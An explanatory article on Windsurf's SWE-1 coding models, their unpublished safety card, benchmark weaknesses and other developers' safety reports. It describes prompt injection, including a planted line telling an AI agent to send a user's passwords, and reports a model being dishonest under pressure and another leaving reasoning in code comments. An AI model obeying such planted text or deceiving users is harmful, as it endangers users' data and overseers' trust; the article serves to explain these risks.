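# Windsurf's SWE-1 Coding Models of May 2025, Released Without a Safety Card

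## What Windsurf released on 15 May 2025

SWE-1 is a family of three AI models for software engineering: SWE-1, SWE-1-lite and SWE-1-mini. Windsurf, a company in Mountain View, California, that makes an AI code editor, released them on 15 May 2025 for use inside that editor. The launch post, now listed under a later owner's name as Cognition's *SWE-1* (2025), calls them "Our First Frontier Models" in its title. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time, though companies and laws define the term differently. Windsurf published performance charts with the announcement but no system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, known risks and safeguards. The lack of a system card does not establish whether Windsurf tested the models for safety without publishing the results, or whether the models were unsafe.

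### The editor and its agent

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded the company in 2021. According to its own history, Cognition's *The Next Chapter*, it began as Exafunction, which made deep-learning workloads run better on graphics processors. In 2022 it became Codeium and moved to AI coding extensions for other companies' editors. It launched its own editor, the Windsurf Editor, in November 2024, and renamed itself Windsurf after the editor in April 2025 (Cognition's *Changelist*, 2025). By then it reported having hundreds of thousands of users.

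Two features of the editor, Windsurf Tab and Cascade, matter for SWE-1. Windsurf Tab tracks what the programmer is doing and predicts the next edit or action without being asked. The programmer presses the tab key to accept the prediction. Cascade is an agent that works on requests the programmer types in ordinary language, often for many steps.

That second way of working is called agentic coding. Earlier assistants suggested text and left the rest to the programmer. An agentic model still produces only text, but some of it consists of tool calls, which are structured requests to open a file, change it or run a command. Cascade carries out each request on the user's machine and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. Windsurf counted about four tool calls per user prompt, up from about three with older models, according to Cognition's *An Update to Our Pricing*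 from April 2025.

Most of what such a model can do, it does through terminal commands. Through a terminal, a program can install software, delete files or send data over the network, as far as the user's account permits. Windsurf (2025) lists in its changelog the features that let Cascade do more on its own. In December 2024 it added a setting, off by default, that let Cascade run commands without asking if the model classed them as safe. Users could also edit an allow list and a deny list. Windsurf added web search in January. In February it added connections to outside tools and "Turbo Mode", in which Cascade runs every terminal command that is not on the deny list. From April, Cascade could put an application on the public web from a single prompt.

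An agent with that reach can do damage by accident as well as through misuse. Scores on coding tasks don't measure either risk, and developers normally report on both in a system card, sometimes called a safety card. Contents vary a good deal, and "model card" often means a shorter version. A full card typically covers how often the model complies with harmful requests and whether it could give real help with, say, a cyberattack. For agents, it may also cover how the model responds to hidden hostile instructions in a web page or code file, and whether it takes destructive steps that nobody requested.

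Until May 2025 Cascade relied heavily on models that Windsurf did not control. A few weeks after the editor's launch, the company explained in Cognition's *Plans and Pricing Updates* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did part of the reasoning and were the expensive part of the product. It was processing hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments) a day with Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and it kept running into Anthropic's capacity limits. Users who ran out of credits could fall back on a model called Cascade Base. In the same post the company said it had built the other models in Cascade itself. SWE-1 therefore looks more like the first in-house model that Windsurf offered as an alternative to the premium ones than its "first family of proprietary AI models", as the launch press release called it.

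### The three models

SWE-1 is the full-size model and runs in Cascade. Windsurf said its tool-call reasoning was at "approximately Claude 3.5 Sonnet levels" and that the model cost less to run. Tool-call reasoning here means choosing a tool, filling in the request correctly and acting sensibly on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a modest standard for comparison, because Cascade had offered Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet since February. SWE-1 could not read images at release, but Windsurf (2025) added this ability in the beta version of the editor on 20 May.

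SWE-1-lite, a mid-sized model built with the same training method, replaced Cascade Base as the agent that people without a subscription would use most. A few weeks earlier, according to Cognition's *An Update to Our Free Plan*, Windsurf had given free users unlimited use of Cascade Base in "Write mode", with the full agent rather than a restricted version. SWE-1-lite could also work with outside tools. InfoQ's *Windsurf Launches SWE-1 Family of Models for Software Engineering* quoted a developer who connected both models to a database service and got errors from SWE-1 but none from SWE-1-lite. Despite the launch post's title, Windsurf ranked SWE-1-lite in it among the "non-frontier, mid-sized models".

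SWE-1-mini powers Windsurf Tab, where suggestions must appear almost instantly to be useful, so Windsurf made it small and fast. It shares much of its training with SWE-1 and SWE-1-lite, but Windsurf trained it further on predicting the user's next action, "as opposed to tool calling". Because it proposes changes that the programmer accepts or ignores, most concerns about agents running commands apply much less to it than to the other two models.

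| Model | Job | Who could use it at launch | Terms at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1 | Full-size agent model in Cascade | Paid users | 0 credits per prompt for a promotional period |
| SWE-1-lite | Mid-sized agent model in Cascade, in place of Cascade Base | Free and paid users | Unlimited |
| SWE-1-mini | Prediction of the next edit or action in Windsurf Tab | Free and paid users | Unlimited |

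Windsurf's launch post gave no parameter counts and named no base model. A base model is an already trained model that a company trains further. This further training, called post-training, often uses reinforcement learning to shape a model's skills and behaviour. Many smaller companies build on a base model from elsewhere because training from scratch costs far more. VentureBeat reported "an extensive in-house training process", which could mean either training from scratch or post-training an existing model. The difference matters for safety documents because a model built on another company's base may inherit both the base's faults and whatever testing its first developer did.

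### Access and price

Windsurf announced the price of SWE-1 in two slightly different ways. Under the credit system it had introduced in April, users paid per prompt, however many steps Cascade then took. The $15-a-month Pro plan included 500 credits, and a further 250 cost $10. The launch post offered SWE-1 to all paid users "for a promotional period of 0 credits per user prompt", while the press release of the same day described it as "available for unlimited use to all paid users". Both meant that paid users could use SWE-1 at launch without spending credits, but only the launch post indicated that the offer was temporary. McKay's *Windsurf Launches SWE-1, Homegrown AI Models for Software Engineering*, which drew on an interview with Windsurf's Anshul Ramachandran, used the phrase "free for now".

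Windsurf seems never to have ended the promotion and started charging for SWE-1. Cognition's *Changelist* (2025) for May, dated 6 June, still listed the model at 0 credits for paid users. By 2 October, Windsurf's pricing page advertised "Unlimited SWE-1", the full-size model, on the Free plan. On 24 December, a free version of its successor, SWE-1.5, replaced SWE-1 as the default model, according to Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 13* (2025). The company abolished credits on the Free, Pro and Teams plans from 19 March 2026, and Cognition's *Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans* (2026) gave SWE-1.5 as its example of a model that users could keep running at no extra charge. A Romanian edition of the documentation, Windsurf's *Modele AI*, still described SWE-1 in July 2026 but did not list it in the price table.

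However, in an undated comment on Product Hunt's *Windsurf Wave 9* page, a user complained that SWE-1 prompts were counting against a quota although the model was supposed to be free. The user may have encountered a metering fault or misread the usage display, but one comment isn't enough to tell.

The product's list of in-house models no longer includes SWE-1 or SWE-1-lite. The newest model in Cognition's documentation (2026), as of November, is SWE-2.1. SWE-1-mini, the smallest of the original three, still supplies the suggestions in Tab.

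### Why Windsurf built its own models

Mohan, then chief executive, said in the press release, "Writing code is only a fraction of what engineers do." Windsurf argued in its launch post that programmers also work in the terminal, look things up, try out the product and interpret user feedback, and that a model trained mainly to write code gets little practice at these tasks. It also objected that developers commonly train coding models on problems that end when the code compiles and passes a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of a program). Real projects are unfinished most of the time, and code that passes a test now may still be hard to build on later. Windsurf had found that models did well in Cascade while a user was guiding them and noticeably worse the longer they ran alone. Its stated goal was to "accelerate software development by 99%", a figure it did not explain. It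 intended SWE-1 as a proof of concept, from a smaller team with less computing power than a research laboratory has.

Cost and supply were also reasons for Windsurf to build its own models. Ramachandran told McKay that owning the models let Windsurf apply its own infrastructure techniques and pass on the savings, though it would continue to offer other companies' models. Supply became an acute problem within weeks, when Windsurf told users in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice.

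Windsurf drew training material from what it calls the shared timeline, a combined record of what the user and the AI do in the editor. It uses the term "flow awareness" for a system built around that record. The record began with edits in the text editor, and Windsurf then added terminal output and some of what the user was looking at in a browser preview. Tab also used other signals, including searches within the editor and, if the user opted in, the clipboard.

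Suppose a developer asks Cascade to add a sign-up form. Cascade writes the form and stops. The developer renames one of the fields by hand, runs the program, gets an error and types "continue". Because the rename and the error are both in the timeline, the model can continue the work without further explanation. (In the simpler example in Windsurf's launch post, the developer edits some code and types "continue", and Cascade incorporates the edits.) A data set of finished programs and passed tests would not include these intermediate steps.

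The timeline also records where a person had to step in. Windsurf could see, across its whole user base, which steps the models completed alone and which ones users corrected, so it could keep track of what to train next. "Flow awareness lets us see exactly where models succeed or fail," Ramachandran said in the press release. He told VentureBeat that he expected the AI to take over more and more of the steps from the human as the models improved. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Windsurf SWE-1* thought the data was very valuable for building fully automated engineers, and guessed that most model developers had to rely on second-hand substitutes.

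It is less clear how directly users' work went into the models. InfoQ reported that Windsurf trained them on user interactions from its editor. Windsurf was less specific, saying that "insight" from the editor had enabled a new data model and a training recipe. One user on Product Hunt asked whether SWE-1 learned from customers' code by default or only with their consent, and whether this differed between free and paid plans. Neither the launch post nor the press release contains an answer. The October 2025 pricing page lists zero data retention as optional on the Free plan and automatic for Teams, but that rule covers data storage some months after Windsurf trained the models.

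### From OpenAI's bid to Cognition

Windsurf launched SWE-1 during a sale that later fell through. In early May 2025, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. The deal had not closed by 15 May. On 11 July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the exclusivity period had expired (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*), and Mohan, Chen and some of their staff left for Google DeepMind. One obstacle to the OpenAI deal was that Microsoft, through its relationship with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property. Google paid $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to the technology. On 14 July Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, signed an agreement to buy the rest of Windsurf, which the company's law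 firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), listed as its intellectual property, product, trademark and team. The parties disclosed no price, according to VentureBeat. Cognition later retired the Windsurf brand and renamed the editor Devin Desktop, a change that YesPress' *Windsurf* dates to June 2026.

The launch post has moved with the company from windsurf.com, where Windsurf still linked to it in June 2025, to Cognition's Devin site. It now lists Cognition as its author and ends with a recruiting link to Cognition's careers page, so someone has edited at least those details. Excerpts copied at the time suggest that the substance is unchanged. Messina, in *Windsurf drops SWE-1*, posted the descriptions of all three models on Product Hunt within two days of the launch, and the Hacker News commenter quoted the sentence about the shared timeline and the training recipe. Both match the present text word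 for word, but they cover only a small part of the post and can't rule out changes elsewhere.

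## How well the performance claims hold up

Windsurf backed the word "frontier" with four charts in its launch post, which Cognition now hosts. Two show results from offline tests, in which the models worked on prepared tasks with no live user. The other two come from an experiment on people who were using the editor. Windsurf concluded that SWE-1 was "close to all of the frontier foundation models" and better than all non-frontier and open-weight models. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.)

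The scores appear only in the post's chart images, and VentureBeat, McKay and InfoQ described the results without figures. The written sources are therefore enough to rank the models roughly, but not to show how far apart they scored. By contrast, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), on a later model in the family, includes a table of scores for eight models on five benchmarks.

### The two offline tests

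The Conversational SWE Task Benchmark starts partway through a task in a Cascade session and measures how well the model handles the user's next request. For example, Cascade might have moved half of a program's settings into a new file when the user types "now the rest, but leave the test settings alone". A judge rates the model's work for helpfulness, efficiency and correctness. A separate measure tracks how accurately the model edits files, presumably meaning whether it changed the files it should have. Windsurf combined all of these into one score from 0 to 10.

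It makes sense to test how well a model works with a person who keeps stepping in. Windsurf argued that models need this ability while they remain imperfect, and many coding benchmarks don't measure it. For example, agents work alone from start to finish in DeepSWE, a public benchmark that Epoch AI tracks.

The End-to-End SWE Task Benchmark is closer to that usual pattern. The model starts a new conversation with a stated goal, and its code has to pass unit tests that Windsurf selected. The score, again from 0 to 10, combines the test pass rate with a judge's score, which may be included to cover what the tests miss.

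Windsurf did not identify the judge in either test. The judge could have been a person or an AI model. An AI model may give higher scores to output that resembles its own, which would matter here if Windsurf had used a Claude model to grade Claude models and their rivals.

Windsurf also did not publish the weights it used to blend the unit-test and judge scores, and these can decide which model wins. For example, on the end-to-end test, a hypothetical model A might pass 90% of the unit tests and get 5 out of 10 from the judge, while model B passes 50% and gets 9. With both scores on the same scale, A wins if the unit tests have more weight, and B wins if the judge's score does.

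| Invented model | Tests passed | Judge's score | Blend, equal weights | Blend, tests count 70% | Blend, judge counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 50% | 9 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

With equal weights the two models tie, although half of what B writes fails its tests. Shifting the weights in either direction puts one of them ahead by 1.6 points. A reader who sees only the blended score can't tell which kind of model produced it. The conversational score is even harder to interpret because it combines more measures. A model that finishes quickly could regain through efficiency some of the points it loses by editing the wrong file.

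Windsurf also did not give the number of tasks, which matters as much as the weights. If a model truly solves 70% of such tasks and the test contains 50, chance alone could easily put its result between about 57% and 83%. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 66% to 74%. A score "close to" the frontier is therefore much weaker evidence of a near-tie with 50 tasks than with 500. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and its leaderboard reports four runs of the full set for each configuration, with a confidence interval for the variation between runs. In notes on a 2026 talk about DeepSWE, the conference organiser AI Engineer points out that a benchmark gives less help in choosing between strong models once their scores bunch together and their intervals overlap. Windsurf's charts gave no error margins, so readers could not check for such overlap.

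Both benchmarks also measured the models inside Cascade. A coding agent's score can depend heavily on its harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a harness that offered only a terminal and 50.7% with Codex CLI, the harness made by its own developer, OpenAI. The same switch moved the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano from just behind mini to just ahead of it. Windsurf trained SWE-1 for Cascade, so SWE-1 had a similar advantage. The Claude models may not have been at much of a disadvantage, since Windsurf had run Cascade largely on them for months. The disadvantage may have been greater for DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, which SWE-1 beat.

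Windsurf reported no results on a public benchmark, though they would have helped with several of these problems. It also offered SWE-1 only inside its own editor, which made it hard for anyone else to run such a benchmark. For a later model, Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports results on SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark, and describes how staff read hundreds of the agents' work logs to find faults in the set-up. Staff also checked that no code repository appeared in both the training tasks and the test. Windsurf's post on SWE-1 mentions no such check, though the company drew on its editor for both the training recipe and the sessions in the conversational test.

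### The experiment on Windsurf's users

In the production experiment, Windsurf gave a percentage of its users a model without telling them which one. Each person kept the same model throughout so that Windsurf could see whether they came back to it. This experiment is the strongest part of the evidence, because real users brought their own work and couldn't favour a model for its name. The comparison models were again from the Claude family, which Windsurf described as the most used in Cascade.

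One of the two metrics was daily lines contributed per user, the average number of lines that Cascade wrote and the user accepted and kept for a fixed time. If Cascade writes 200 lines for a user on Monday, and she accepts 150 but deletes 30 of them before the time is up, her count is 120. If a second user keeps 40 lines, the average is 80. Including a third user who never opens Cascade that day would lower the average to about 53. Windsurf did not say whether it counts inactive users or how long the fixed time was.

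Counting only the lines that users keep is better than counting all the lines a model generates. Windsurf's Kevin Hou said in a 2025 keynote that the editor generated about 90 million lines a day, and AI Engineer noted beside that figure that generated code measures neither retained code nor productivity. But longer code still scores higher when only kept lines count. If users keep both versions, a model that writes 120 lines scores three times as high as one that does the same task in 40.

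Cascade contribution rate, the other metric, is the percentage of changes that came from Cascade, counting only files that Cascade has edited at least once. If Cascade changes 60 lines in a file and the user changes 20 by hand, the rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Windsurf chose this measure to correct for how often people use a model and how readily it makes edits. But mistakes can still raise the rate. If Cascade then has to rewrite 40 of its 60 lines because they were wrong, and the rewrites count as changes, the rate rises to 100 out of 120, or 83%.

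Both metrics measure use and acceptance. They would reflect many errors indirectly, because people tend to delete code that visibly fails, but not errors that nobody notices in time. For example, Cascade might write 30 lines that paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, a classic security hole. If the page works and the user keeps the code, all 30 lines count in SWE-1's favour. Code that becomes hard to change a year later also scores no worse.

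Acceptance also depends on speed. Windsurf listed "speed to output" among the things that daily lines reflect. Cognition later let users compare models side by side in the editor, and published the first rankings in *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, subtitled "The People Want Speed". Speed is useful in a coding model, but it may account for some of SWE-1's results.

The post does not report how many people took part in the experiment, for how long, or whether Windsurf assigned the models at random, all of which a reader would need to judge the results. Price could also have distorted them. McKay wrote that Windsurf swapped SWE-1 into real sessions alongside Cascade Base "at zero credits". If the Claude groups were spending credits on each prompt and the SWE-1 group was not, the SWE-1 group had a reason to use Cascade more, regardless of how well SWE-1 worked. Windsurf may well have charged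 every group the same, but it did not say.

McKay reported that users in the experiment accepted and retained more code from SWE-1 than from other models. But Windsurf claimed only that SWE-1 "appears to be near-industry-leading", which suggests that at least one Claude model did better on at least one metric.

It added that this was no great surprise, because SWE-1 was "built and overfit" to the way people use Cascade. Overfitting is normally a fault, because a model that fits its training material too closely does worse on anything else. Ramachandran described the model to McKay as "slightly overfit", and McKay took that to be the aim. This is a fair defence for someone choosing a model inside Windsurf, who needs to know how it performs in Cascade. But it does little to support the claim that SWE-1 was a frontier model, because that claim invites comparison with models that people use in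 many settings.

### What "frontier" meant, and which rivals Windsurf tested

Cognition's copy of the launch post uses "frontier" more loosely than its title suggests. Windsurf placed SWE-1 above "frontier models from the leading open-weight alternatives" and paired "non-frontier" with "mid-sized". The word there seems to mean a developer's full-size model, whether or not it is among the best. SWE-1 easily qualifies in that sense. The case is weaker if "frontier" has its usual meaning of at or near the best available. Windsurf partly conceded this, saying SWE-1 was "not the absolute frontier" but showed promise of competing with the leaders.

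Ramachandran was equally frank with reporters. "Even our benchmark shows it's not objectively better than all the other models," he told VentureBeat. According to McKay, SWE-1 did not quite match even Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every measure. In its press release of the same day, Windsurf made a stronger claim than its own staff did. It promised "frontier-class performance across real-world developer workflows" without mentioning these limits, giving test figures or naming rivals.

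The text of the launch post names Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models as rivals. Some press reports added GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. BusinessGhana, apparently republishing a TechCrunch story, reported Windsurf as saying that its internal tests put SWE-1 about level with those two models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article added that SWE-1 seemed to fall short of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Windsurf launches its own AI models for software engineers* makes the same comparison in similar words, so it may well draw on the same story. MarkTechPost also attributed a comparison with GPT-4.1 to Windsurf, but without Gemini. Its article is not very reliable, though, because it rewords Mohan's remarks from the press release and still puts them in quotation marks.

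VentureBeat, which interviewed Ramachandran, mentioned GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only as examples of models that people could already use for coding. The longer list most likely came from a chart label, the launch video or a briefing to reporters. If the two models were in the charts, Windsurf tested SWE-1 against OpenAI and Google models but left that out of its description of the test. If they weren't, Windsurf's claim that SWE-1 was close to "all" the frontier models rested on one company's models.

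Most accounts put SWE-1 roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the press reports, only BusinessGhana and Tech Edition compared it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both ranked it lower, though they may share a source. If these accounts are right, SWE-1 was a respectable first model from a small team, about one generation behind the best models.

### Early users and an outside test

Early reactions varied widely, and some of the warmest came from people who showed little sign of having used the models. A Product Hunt commenter called the family "seriously impressive" while looking forward to trying it. InfoQ quoted a technical leader, Leonardo Gonzalez, who wrote that SWE-1 "changes the game", with no account of any work he had done with it. The web developer who ran into the database error still called it "super impressive so far". Another Product Hunt user thought SWE-1 was the worst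 model in Windsurf and wrote, "Even Claude 3.5 is better." The same user had been keen to give Windsurf feedback but was angry at having to do so through Gartner, an outside company with its own data policies.

Replying to Messina's post, a user named Ron Hessing linked to a website that compared the models in Windsurf. He wrote that SWE-1 did not look much different there from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that all the models seemed to perform very similarly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SWE-1 in particular performs well.

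The coding-tool reviewer GosuCoder tested SWE-1 and SWE-1-lite more systematically, and Geeky Gadgets summarised the results without giving scores. SWE-1 was fast, wrote new code and user interfaces well, and was competitive with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-1-lite passed several of GosuCoder's own unit tests. However, tool calls sometimes failed and could send the agent into a loop of errors. Both models also had trouble understanding and editing complex existing code, and their results varied considerably.

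Those weaknesses are in areas where Windsurf claimed SWE-1 was strong. Windsurf singled out tool-call reasoning in its one-line description of the model, and it designed the conversational benchmark around work already under way. A single reviewer's test can't refute Windsurf's results, especially since the summary doesn't include the number of tasks. But the variation is a reason to want repeated runs and error bars from both the reviewer and Windsurf.

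### The dispute over company-built benchmarks

When Cognition released SWE-1.7 in July 2026, people again objected that a company tends to win on its own tests. In mekpro's Hacker News thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a commenter suggested that Cognition and its rival Cursor each drew training data and benchmarks from the same user logs and so "naturally overfit", without intending to deceive. Another pointed out that Cognition had also reported results on two benchmarks it did not build.

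Those results give the critics some support. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-1.7* that the model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, against 24.5% for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On the public Terminal-Bench, the two models were almost level, at 81.5% and 81.0%. SWE-1.7 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 on FrontierCode but lost to it on both public tests. However, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode.

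The pattern may have an innocent explanation, which is that Cognition trained SWE-1.7 to be good at what FrontierCode measures. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of test, which judges whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, using 150 tasks that open-source developers wrote for their own projects. Outsiders could at least compare SWE-1.7's results on the company's benchmark with its results on two public ones and argue about the difference, but Windsurf gave them no such comparison for SWE-1.

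## What was documented, and what other coding models published

Windsurf's launch post for SWE-1 covers performance, product design and plans for later models. It has no safety section, but it mentions in passing some of what a system card normally contains.

### What Windsurf disclosed about SWE-1

| Item | Status | What the launch post contains |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not in the launch post | A "training recipe", but no starting model |
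| Size | Partly disclosed | Relative terms only, such as "mid-sized" and "small" |
| Training data | Partly disclosed | The shared timeline, unfinished work and long tasks, with no list of data sets |
| Users' consent to training | Not in the launch post | Nothing |
| Response to harmful requests | Not in the launch post | Nothing |
| Security of generated code | Not in the launch post | Scores for helpfulness, efficiency, correctness and passing unit tests |
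| Resistance to instructions hidden in files | Not in the launch post | A list of the material that the models read |
| Behaviour with terminal access | Not in the launch post | The terminal as a source of information for the model |
| Outside testing | Not in the launch post | Windsurf's own tests only |

Information missing from the launch post may exist elsewhere. Companies also document products in manuals, security pages and privacy policies, and some share test results privately with large customers. Windsurf, for example, documented command controls in its changelog, though these are part of the editor and apply to any model running in it.

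Windsurf's optional setting for skipping approval relies on the model to judge whether a command is safe. For developers who had picked SWE-1, that model was presumably SWE-1 itself, and Windsurf gave no figure for how often it misjudged commands. If a developer asks Cascade to free up disk space, for example, the same command could delete a cache folder, which is harmless, or a folder of unsaved work, depending on the path. A tester could give the model a few hundred such choices and count how often it classed harmful commands as safe and harmless ones as unsafe.

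Hidden instructions are a separate hazard, usually called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in the file as if it were the user's instruction. An attacker might add a line to a project's documentation instructing any AI agent to send the user's passwords to a certain address. Developers measure the risk by planting similar lines and counting how often the agent follows them.

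Windsurf described the growing range of material in the shared timeline purely as an advantage, but strangers can write some of it. If an installer prints a hostile message to the terminal, Cascade reads it along with everything else. The feature that made SWE-1 useful therefore also gave attackers more places to put such messages, though this doesn't mean the model was easy to fool.

The post is compatible with two practices that users would probably feel differently about consenting to. A company can look at where users correct its models to decide which skills to train next and then write its own exercises, or it can train on the recorded sessions themselves.

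### The question of the base model

The best-known guess about SWE-1's origin comes from a commenter called kcorbitt in the Hacker News thread *Windsurf SWE-1*. He thought it very unlikely that Windsurf had done its own pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because the company would probably have bragged about it. He guessed that Windsurf had post-trained an open model that was already good at coding, "like Qwen 2.5" from the Chinese company Alibaba. He offered no inside knowledge, and he named Qwen as an example.

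The launch post neither confirms nor contradicts him. When Windsurf wrote of building "a completely new data model", it meant the shared timeline, not an AI model trained from scratch. The company's small team and limited computing power are more consistent with post-training an existing model than with training a new one.

The later models in the family fit the guess too.

| Model | Announced | Starting point |
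|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.5 | 29 October 2025 | Unnamed |
| SWE-1.6 (preview) | 1 March 2026 | The same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 8 July 2026 | Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| SWE-2 | 10 September 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot |
| SWE-2 Flash | 4 November 2026 | Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines |
| SWE-2.1 | 24 November 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot |

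All of these date from after Cognition bought Windsurf, so they are weak evidence about the earlier owner's decision. Still, even with more money and computing power, Cognition started from another company's model every time from SWE-1.7 onwards. Windsurf most likely made SWE-1 by post-training an open model, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it.

Windsurf reported that SWE-1 beat the leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If the guess is right that SWE-1 started as a Qwen model, part of that result would be Windsurf improving on the model it started with, which is a real achievement but a different one from beating a competitor's model.

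### Codex, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released Codex, a cloud-based coding agent, on 16 May 2025, the day after SWE-1. An accompanying addendum to an existing system card covered requests to write malware, prompt injection and the risks of giving an agent network access. At the time, Codex ran in an isolated container without internet access.

The addendum could be short because the model behind Codex was a version of OpenAI's o3, which already had a card. A smaller company that builds on a documented model can likewise name the base, refer readers to the existing tests and report only what its own training changed. Windsurf named no base, so its users couldn't look up anyone else's tests either.

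Anthropic published a far longer card, of more than 100 pages, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. It includes tests of malicious coding requests and prompt injection, and an assessment of whether the models pursue goals of their own. It would be unreasonable to expect the same from a company of Windsurf's size. The Codex addendum is the fairer comparison, although OpenAI is also much bigger than Windsurf was.

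A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, reportedly explaining that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one. By that reasoning, a model that its maker calls "frontier" should have a card. Windsurf could reply that it used the word loosely and had placed SWE-1 short of the absolute frontier. That would exempt SWE-1 under OpenAI's reasoning, but it would also mean that "frontier" in the title of the launch post did not have its usual meaning.

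OpenAI's reasoning did not bind Windsurf. It also suits some risks better than others. A model less capable than the best available adds little to the risk of giving attackers abilities they could not get before. But a model that deletes the wrong folder or follows a planted instruction does the same damage regardless of how capable it is, and weaker models may well make such mistakes more often.

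### Two specialised coding models

Meta's Code World Model is a fairly small open-weight model, with 32 billion parameters, that writes code and reasons about what code will do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests on cyberattacks and on chemical or biological weapons, two areas that Meta's own rules treat as potentially catastrophic. Meta also ran a preliminary test of honesty.

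Meta compared Code World Model with three models that people could already download (Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) to see whether releasing it would add to what an attacker already had. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11, where a challenge counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them which kinds of weakness to look for and supplied the answer whenever they failed a step. On a test of practical virology, Code World Model scored 23.8%, slightly above the human experts' 22.0% but below the other three models. Meta put the model within its "moderate" risk threshold and released it.

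Meta also published a less flattering result on honesty. The MASK test uses 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it knows. Where the testers could establish what the model knew, Code World Model's final answers were honest 44.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Prompting Code World Model to state what it knew and weigh the conflict openly raised its score to about 57%. Meta did not know whether the prompt would make the model worse at other tasks.

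Meta's work also has gaps. Meta did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its restraint, which anyone with the weights can attempt. Its hacking agents had only a command line and Python. None of its three test areas covers the ordinary hazards of an agent in an editor, such as obeying a planted instruction. The report is dated 11 May 2026, after the weights became public, so it is unclear from the date alone what users could read when they first downloaded the model.

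Meta also disclosed that it had tested for power-seeking and for resistance to correction. It found nothing concerning, but left the results out because it considered the research too immature to interpret. Without that one remark, no outsider would have known about the tests, and Windsurf could likewise have run safety tests that it never disclosed.

Composer 2 is closer to SWE-1, because its maker, Cursor, also sells an AI code editor and trained the model to work inside it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) includes most of the technical detail that Windsurf left out. It names the base model, Kimi K2.5, and gives its size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It also explains why Cursor chose that base over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, how Cursor trained it further, and how Cursor's private benchmark differs from public ones. The selection tests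 Cursor lists cover coding knowledge, tracking many edits to a file, and how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, but not safety.

The main text has no tests of harmful requests or prompt injection, and none specifically of the security of the code that Composer 2 writes. Some of it relates to safety. Cursor trained the model in isolated virtual machines and filtered all their internet traffic. It monitored the model for unusual behavior during training and found, for example, that it began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor also tested whether the model leaves files alone when the user has only asked a question, a modest but relevant check on an agent that can edit anything. Refusals are mentioned only in a note to the benchmark results. OpenAI's safety filters had refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored each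 as zero.

Cursor published a detailed technical report that would not serve as a system card. Meta published something close to one, but it leaves out much of what a user of a coding agent would want to know. Windsurf's launch post has less safety information than either, and less technical detail than Cursor's report.

### From SWE-1.5 to SWE-2.1

Cognition's first announcements after it took over the SWE family were much like Windsurf's. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) is a short post about speed and coding performance that links to a longer research announcement. The post gives the model's size as "hundreds of billions of parameters", which is more detail than Windsurf disclosed about SWE-1, but it has no safety content.

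When Cognition previewed SWE-1.6, it reported faults in the model's behaviour but treated them as user experience problems. The model had learned to search through code with terminal commands instead of the dedicated tools, because commands were more flexible and faster. Users then had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, and complex commands made it harder to follow what the model was doing. This is also a safety problem, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely and may switch approval off. There's AI For That's *SWE 1.6* dates the general release to 7 April 2026 and relays Cognition's claim that the finished model overused the terminal less often.

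Cognition began discussing safety as a separate topic with SWE-1.7 because of the base model. The day after the launch, Cognition (2026) wrote on X that concerns about Chinese base models "are real". Kimi K2.7 had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition had therefore trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness, and wrote that the model now matched American models on evaluations.

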